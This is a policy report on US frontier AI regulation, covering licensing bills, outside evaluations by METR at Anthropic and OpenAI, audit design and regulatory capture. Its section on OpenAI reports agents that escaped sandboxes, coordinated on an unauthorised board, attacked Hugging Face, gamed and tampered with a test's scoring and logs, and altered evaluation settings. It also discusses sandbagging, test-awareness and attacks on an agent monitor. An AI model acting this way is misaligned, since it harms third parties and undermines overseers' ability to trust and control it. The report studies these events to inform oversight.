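On this reasoning, the government could fairly easily defend a refusal to approve the hacking model, since the regulator would object to its ability to break into computers and not to any opinion in its output. A refusal based on a model's skill at political persuasion would be much harder to defend. China's launch test shows how a safety review can also protect a government from criticism, so Congress should list the dangers a regulator may consider.

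The Supreme Court set conditions for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and carry the burden of proof. If courts applied the same conditions to AI, the MONITOR Act would need short deadlines and quick court review. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would face less legal risk under these conditions because it doesn't let officials refuse a model for what it can say or do.

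### Use before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had asked whether the model was fit for release, so approval before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups therefore asked for independent evaluations before a company deploys a model, whether internally or externally.

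S. 2938 doesn't require approval for internal use, since it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company would still have to take part in the testing programme and hand over what the Energy Department requested. But whatever the tests found, it could use a dangerous model for years to write its software and design its next models. Strict rules on release alone could make internal use more attractive.

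Companies can reasonably object that they run new versions of a model all the time, and that a government check on each one would stop their research. Congress could, for example, limit the check to a model's first use with internet access, or to models that work for long periods without supervision. It could also require the check only when a new version is clearly more capable than the last.

The check is also risky, because evaluators have to run a model to learn what it can do. The July attack began in this kind of evaluation. Before the SAFE AI Act's evaluators tested the hacking model, they would need to isolate it from outside networks and from the company's own systems, assume it might find a way out, and have someone ready to shut it down. The draft would put the government in charge of a kind of test that has already gone badly wrong at a leading company, so CAISI should probably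 write its first standard for its own laboratories.

### Other proposals in Congress

By September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Unlike the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

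Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published her own framework for frontier AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry only if it replaces state laws with a single national rule. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

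Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than Schiff. In September, he and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies would need the department's permission to work on advanced AI, and its secretary would decide what counts as advanced. They would also have to give the secretary full access to their data centres and computer systems. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Because companies would need a permit before development, the bill would cover even a hacking model that was never released, but officials would have to judge the model before it existed.

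## What outside evaluators can establish about an AI system

All of these designs, from New York's hiring audits to federal licensing, depend on outsiders being able to work out how a company's systems behave. Some of the best evidence on whether they can comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In 2026 it sent investigators into Anthropic and OpenAI. They learned a good deal that the public didn't know, but each company set limits on what they could examine or publish.

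### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help build their successors, capabilities may advance faster than the company's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

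METR called its access to Anthropic "unprecedented". According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it saw training metrics, computing budgets, forecasts for a future model and test scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR could not insist on it because it was there by invitation.

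METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. That range is wide for a regulator, because a year at Anthropic could now bring the progress that took 16 months at the old pace, or the progress that took three years.

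METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. An outside evaluator is useful here because staff who feel 12 times faster may not notice that the company's models are improving only twice as fast.

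Readers can't check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to the assessment, the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

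Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable safety argument as well as a commercial one, since publishing methods for faster AI development would make the problem worse. But the argument doesn't apply to showing the evidence to a government. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials read verifiers' unredacted reports. Without such a law, Congress could subpoena the material, as Mowshowitz recommends.

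### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

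The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but they thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

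On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's publication may not have prompted this statement, since an earlier filing had already said that Anthropic might meet the threshold imminently.

Expert evaluators can also find problems without access to unreleased models, by reviewing the evidence in a developer's risk report. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

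### Six days at OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running many copies of its AI agents in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate programs. The agents found ways to communicate, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems.

According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They focused on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident.

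Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and METR found that about 700 joined the attack. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

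The investigators also improved on OpenAI's explanation. According to The Decoder, the company had first said that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents from breaking in to study the grader.

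OpenAI redacted little that was important to these conclusions, so readers can see more of the reasoning than in the Anthropic assessment. But the investigation was much narrower. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. That was six days after the main period under investigation ended. Three people couldn't read everything 1,200 agents had written, so they relied on an AI model from the same family as the agents. Such a model might overlook the kinds of deception it would attempt itself.

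In a separate exercise, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand records from an airline and decide for itself which days to examine. No US law yet creates an equivalent for AI.

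### Who may speak to an evaluator?

Documents rarely explain everything, so evaluators also need employees who will talk to them candidly. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job.

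OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company can have good reasons to control what its staff send to outsiders, because a careless message could reveal a security weakness or give a rival an idea. Outsiders can't judge whether the three researchers broke reasonable rules without seeing the messages and the policies. But other employees don't know exactly what they're allowed to share either, and their safest response is to tell evaluators less. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

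Existing law gives limited protection to employees who speak to outside evaluators. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators among the people safety staff can take their concerns to. The state's new register of auditors protects an auditor's own employees, but not the client's employees who answer the auditor's questions.

A law could require companies to name the staff who work on the subject of an audit and let the auditor interview them without a manager present. It could protect any honest answer within the audit's scope and require the auditor to keep trade secrets. Employees would know whom they could speak to and about what, and a company could still punish someone who sent confidential files to a competitor.

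### The limits of testing

Even with complete access, testing works better for proving danger than for proving safety. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a secure network, the model can do it. If the attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used poor instructions, weak tools or too little time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release evaluation and ran only a small number of its own tests, while criminals can keep trying for months.

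The arithmetic behind the drug-trial example also shows how much a clean test of an AI agent proves. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *r* of its runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this at 5 percent gives

*r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 1,000 runs without misbehavior, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the agent misbehaves in less than about 0.3 percent of runs. If a company runs that agent 100,000 times a day, it could still misbehave nearly 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles normal use. A test of OpenAI's agents one at a time could have missed the July attack, because the agents built on each other's work.

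Test results can be badly misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. It may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR (2026) raised models' awareness of testing as a concern in its March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage. Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of how a model behaves in ordinary work, provided that the model hasn't tampered with them.

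Evaluators have often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is cheating or suspects it is being tested. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming weaker evidence.

Tests also go out of date quickly. METR reported in November that the length of software tasks a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a test's hardest tasks are four times as long as today's best model can manage, a new model would reach that level after two doublings, or just over seven months. The length would grow about tenfold between yearly audits in Illinois. Anthropic's own benchmarks are already losing their value because its models get so many of the answers right.

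### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to interpret if it states how much the auditor could check. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The paper accompanied the launch of AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded in January.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit with some outside testing and restricted access, much like the evaluations that Fortune (2026) says AI companies already use. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires deeper access to non-public information. Level 3 relies even less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The Decoder describes it as "treaty-grade", meaning good enough for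 countries that don't trust each other.

Access can vary greatly even when the same organisation does the evaluating, as METR's recent work shows. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written.

| METR's task | What it could use | The company's control over publication |
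|---|---|---|
| Review Anthropic's report on misalignment | The company's internal report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Investigate the Hugging Face attack | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Redacted little of importance |
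| Assess the pace of progress at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Redacted most of the key evidence |

The statement that METR "independently evaluated" a system could describe any of these assessments. The assessment in which the evaluator had the most access also had the most important redactions, as expected, since a company that shows an evaluator more has more to hide from its competitors.

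All four depended on the company's honesty. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR warned that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the process. A dishonest developer could, for instance, give the evaluator a tamer model than the one its staff use. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to compare a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested with a fingerprint of the weights running in the company's data centre. It would have to take the second fingerprint itself, or use hardware the company couldn't secretly alter. It would also need to know that the company had no other data centre. Each of these steps requires more intrusive access than METR had.

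Deeper access makes the evaluator a more attractive target for thieves. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor that held a frontier model's weights would need security as good as the developer's.

### People and money

AI evaluators have no common qualification, so any count of them depends on who seems competent. The staffing of METR's assessment gives a better idea of how many a country would need. Two and a half people spent 11 weeks, or about half a person-year, studying only one question. If a full audit covered five subjects of similar difficulty, such as hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, security and the pace of AI research, it would take about 2.6 person-years. Auditing the six companies in the White House Accord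 once a year would need about 16 full-time specialists, while keeping five such teams permanently in each company would need 75.

The Decoder reports that AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff. That is $460,000 to $930,000 per person per year, including overheads, depending on whether the money has to last two years or one. At those rates, the staff for an assessment like METR's would cost roughly $250,000 to $500,000. Computing could add a similar amount, since METR used about $400,000 of free credits in the Hugging Face investigation. Five such assessments would cost about $3 million to $4.5 million, or up to 35 minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue.

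Large developers can easily afford this, so the shortage of people is the harder problem. AVERI's planned staff of 14 couldn't quite cover the yearly audits, and even the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit would be less than half the number needed for permanent teams. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough at the same rates to pay 75 people for one to two years, but it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had been discussing a job there and received an offer, but declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

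## Regulatory capture: evidence and safeguards

Regulators face conflicts like the one over Anthropic's job offer, but on a larger scale, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or could easily get jobs there.

People use the term "regulatory capture" loosely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, apply it only when industry influence causes a policy outcome that harms the public. Under this definition, an agency isn't captured if it corrects a badly drafted rule after a company complains, or if it writes a weak rule through its own mistake. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because it depends on what the public interest is. Experts interviewed for the paper named 14 goals for AI regulation, ranging from preventing harm to legal certainty.

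### Three routes to capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can protect them from competition. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided what airlines could fly between American cities and had not let a new major carrier start up since 1938.

Customers rarely fight rules that favor established companies, because each customer loses so little. Suppose a licensing rule for AI models costs each of 100 million subscribers $2 a year and earns four established developers an extra $50 million apiece. Hardly anyone would write to Congress over $2, but each developer could profitably spend millions defending the rule.

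Sincere campaigners can unintentionally help companies get such rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls these campaigners "Baptists", after the churchgoers whose support for bans on Sunday alcohol sales helped bootleggers. When a technology is new, campaigners can shape how lawmakers understand it, and industry lobbyists can then turn the resulting rules to their advantage. Rules can burden smaller rivals simply by imposing a fixed cost. The $5 million audit in the Illinois example would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company just above the state's threshold, but less than a hundredth of a percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate.

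Capture can also occur when regulators depend on the industry for information and staff. Officials who learn about AI mainly from AI companies may come to see its risks as the companies do. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel points out that the usual remedies have drawbacks. Borrowing staff from companies builds expertise but raises worries about their loyalties. Regulatory sandboxes, in which officials supervise trials of new products, may favour the companies that take part.

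Independent research is a weaker check on industry influence than it might seem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of computer science academics have at some point worked for or taken money from big technology companies. It also reports that a paper on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose business affiliations held by five of its 17 authors.

Money and politics provide a third route to capture. Companies can fund the politicians who oversee a regulator, or campaign against them. Politicians can also capture a regulator for their own purposes, such as sparing a donor or punishing a critic, which may serve the public badly even though the industry as a whole gains nothing.

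### What AI policy experts worry about

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, four of them in Europe and the UK. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They first asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

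Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews touched on using regulation to shut out competitors, and one expert thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." Stigler's theory may therefore fit frontier AI less well than it fit airlines, at least while the cost of computing power keeps out more competitors than any regulation does.

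The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies do this when, for example, they persuade officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or when they publish their own safety practices and so define what a reasonable rule looks like. California and New York later built their laws around safety frameworks that companies had invented. Regulators therefore started from the companies' ideas, but this doesn't prove capture, because the frameworks may have been the best material available.

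Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academia in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in 9. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, where they know far more than their opponents. Another expert said that technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening.

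Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the state frontier laws existed. The counts show which channels these experts worried about but don't measure how much each one changed a law.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether client payment corrupts auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to commission a yearly audit. The plant hires the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement, run with that regulator at 473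 plants.

They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other half they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
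4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

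The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests incentives mattered more than the honesty of individual firms.

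Gujarat's existing safeguards had not kept auditors honest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to recertify every two years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings. But repeating the readings helps less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired.

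Copying this for AI would be difficult. Competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whereas two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. The small number of developers is also a problem. If each client has a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, an auditor with 15 factories has less than a 4 percent chance of avoiding repeat visits altogether, while an auditor with two AI developers would have a 64 percent chance. A regulator would therefore have to re-check nearly every AI audit. At the earlier estimate of up to $4.5 million per company, repeating full assessments for all six signatories of the White House Accord would cost up to $27 million a year and occupy evaluators who are already scarce.

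### Boeing and PIP

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company's staff act for its regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees. From 2009, Boeing chose these employees itself, and they reported to Boeing managers instead of directly to the FAA.

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Congressional investigators later uncovered a 2016 Boeing survey of staff who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

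The FAA's own decisions made matters worse. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if left unfixed. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Congress had also helped Boeing less than a month before the first crash when, after lobbying by manufacturers, it passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more.

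Delegation doesn't always end this way. US airlines became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. The FAA also had few alternatives. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI law that relied on a developer's internal safety team would need similar protections.

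PIP, a French company, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its outside certifier, or "notified body", the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland didn't test the implants or examine the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

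TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was a victim of the fraud too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to act on evidence of a problem. In 2021, a Paris appeals court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence.

The PIP case is weaker evidence of capture than the Gujarat case, because nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its business. But a certifier that depends on its clients has little reason to do more than the rules require, which in this case was little. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years. It also normally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. AI evaluators who see only the model and documents that a developer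 has prepared for them are in much the same position as PIP's inspectors.

### Money in the midterms

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

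The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

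The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both camps did badly in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a losing Republican Senate candidate. Most Republicans either camp backed in close races also lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

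Election results may be the wrong measure of Leading the Future's influence, however. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money can hardly change who wins but may earn the winner's goodwill. The attacks on Bores may also deter state legislators from supporting strict AI laws. Even if the attacks didn't cause his defeat, few politicians would want to face an $8 million campaign. The industry can easily afford to keep spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, less than half a day's revenue for Anthropic.

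The split within the industry offers some protection, since each camp has reason to expose the other. But Public First can't replace a public-interest lobby, because a donor connected to Anthropic may sincerely want safer AI and still prefer rules that Anthropic already follows and its competitors don't.

### From companies to government and back

Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much the "revolving door" between industry and government mattered in 2024, though several expected it to get worse once AI laws existed. One pointed out that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. In France, Cédric O left a ministerial post and co-founded the AI company Mistral, then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would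 have helped Mistral.

People have since moved in both directions between the AI industry and government. In 2025 Michael Kratsios left Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, to run the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. In Britain, former prime minister Rishi Sunak, whose government had set up the UK AI Safety Institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and said he would give the money to charity. The committee that reviews such jobs told him not to lobby the British government for two years after leaving office.

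None of these moves proves that anyone made a decision to please an employer, and a government that refused to hire from the industry would understand AI less well. The danger of capture is greatest when an official who must decide on a company's model can expect a job there, so a federal licensing system would need stricter employment rules than an agency that only publishes research.

### OpenAI's blueprint for federal law

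The easiest way for a company to influence a law is to supply the first draft. OpenAI published its "blueprint for a federal framework" on June 2, 2026, the same week that the House sponsors released the Great American AI Act and Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint proposes that Congress adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws nationally and override state laws on the same risks.

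The blueprint goes further than those state laws in some respects. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and certified private assessors would periodically examine developers' security and their use of AI to speed up AI research. Developers would get no blanket protection from liability. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

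The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint line by line and found several provisions that could allow regulatory capture. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with developers on methods for measuring self-improving AI, using the developers' own figures. The institute considers this the companies' most durable source of influence, since whoever designs the measurement largely decides what counts as dangerous. It says a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". The institute recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

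The institute also objects to the staffing plan. CAISI would recruit experts for temporary posts, many of them inevitably from AI companies, but the blueprint contains no rules on conflicts of interest or waiting periods. Developers would choose and pay their auditors. The institute suggests that government staff could do the assessments themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers. This would be quicker to arrange and harder for companies to influence.

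These criticisms don't show that OpenAI has achieved regulatory capture. It published its proposal, and Congress can reject the self-serving parts. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a stricter system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The institute calls this a "sharply different answer", but the 737 MAX shows that an agency with the power to refuse approval can still rely too heavily on the company it regulates. Congress will find it harder to resist either company's ideas if it has no staff who can write an alternative.

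### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An AI regulator also needs protection from politicians, and the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed the main protection. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging wrongdoing, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Michigan Public reports that he also fired Democratic members of other agencies, including those that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

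The Court treated the FTC's work as executive because the agency issues binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues in federal court. A federal board that licensed AI models or fined developers would have similar powers, so its members would be no better protected from removal by the president than the FTC's. A developer that wanted a favourable decision could then lobby the White House instead of persuading the board.

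The Court left the position of some public bodies unsettled. It cited an earlier case that distinguished executive powers from those "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress make laws. Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a board that investigated AI incidents and published its findings, as long as another agency enforced the rules. No court has yet approved such a design for AI.

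The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other ways to limit a president's influence. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can require a quorum before a board may act, or a supermajority for its decisions. If the president's party holds a bare majority of the seats, a supermajority decision needs at least one vote from the other party.

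Such voting rules can backfire. Suppose an AI board has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act, so the president's party can't act alone. If the president fires the other two members and doesn't replace them, the board can't act at all. If developers need the board's approval, all new releases then stop. But if developers may release models unless the board objects, the board can no longer stop any release, so a president opposed to AI regulation could disable it by dismissing two people.

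The Court's majority thought presidential control made government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. That is a serious argument, particularly for decisions as important as whether to halt a leading company's model. Independence from the president also doesn't guarantee independence from industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent commission, and it still kept new airlines out for decades. But voters can only punish a president for interference they know about, and they are unlikely to notice when an official quietly drops an investigation.

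The decision rests on the president's powers under the US Constitution, so it doesn't stop states from protecting members of their own oversight boards. This is another reason for Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws.

### Matching safeguards to pressures

Safeguards work best against particular kinds of pressure, and each has a weakness.

| Source of pressure | Safeguard | Main weakness |
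|---|---|---|
| Auditors want to be hired again | A public body assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund | There are few qualified auditors |
| An auditor grows close to one client | Rotation | The auditor may still hope to return |
| Officials hope for jobs in the industry | A ban on joining companies they regulated for a set period | Fewer experts may apply |
| Companies control the evidence | Surprise inspections, re-checks and published findings | Some findings have to stay secret |
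| Fixed costs burden smaller rivals | Size thresholds, and fees based on revenue | Dangerous models can come from small companies |
| Politicians steer the regulator | Published reasons, and several overseers with different appointers | Decisions take longer |

Assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees are the safeguards with the strongest evidence, because Gujarat tested them together and both the audit reports and the pollution changed. None of the frontier AI laws or bills described here clearly uses either safeguard for private auditors. A law could charge each large developer a fee based on its revenue and let the regulator assign the auditor. The regulator might then steer work towards auditors the administration liked, but random assignment among qualified firms would reduce that risk.

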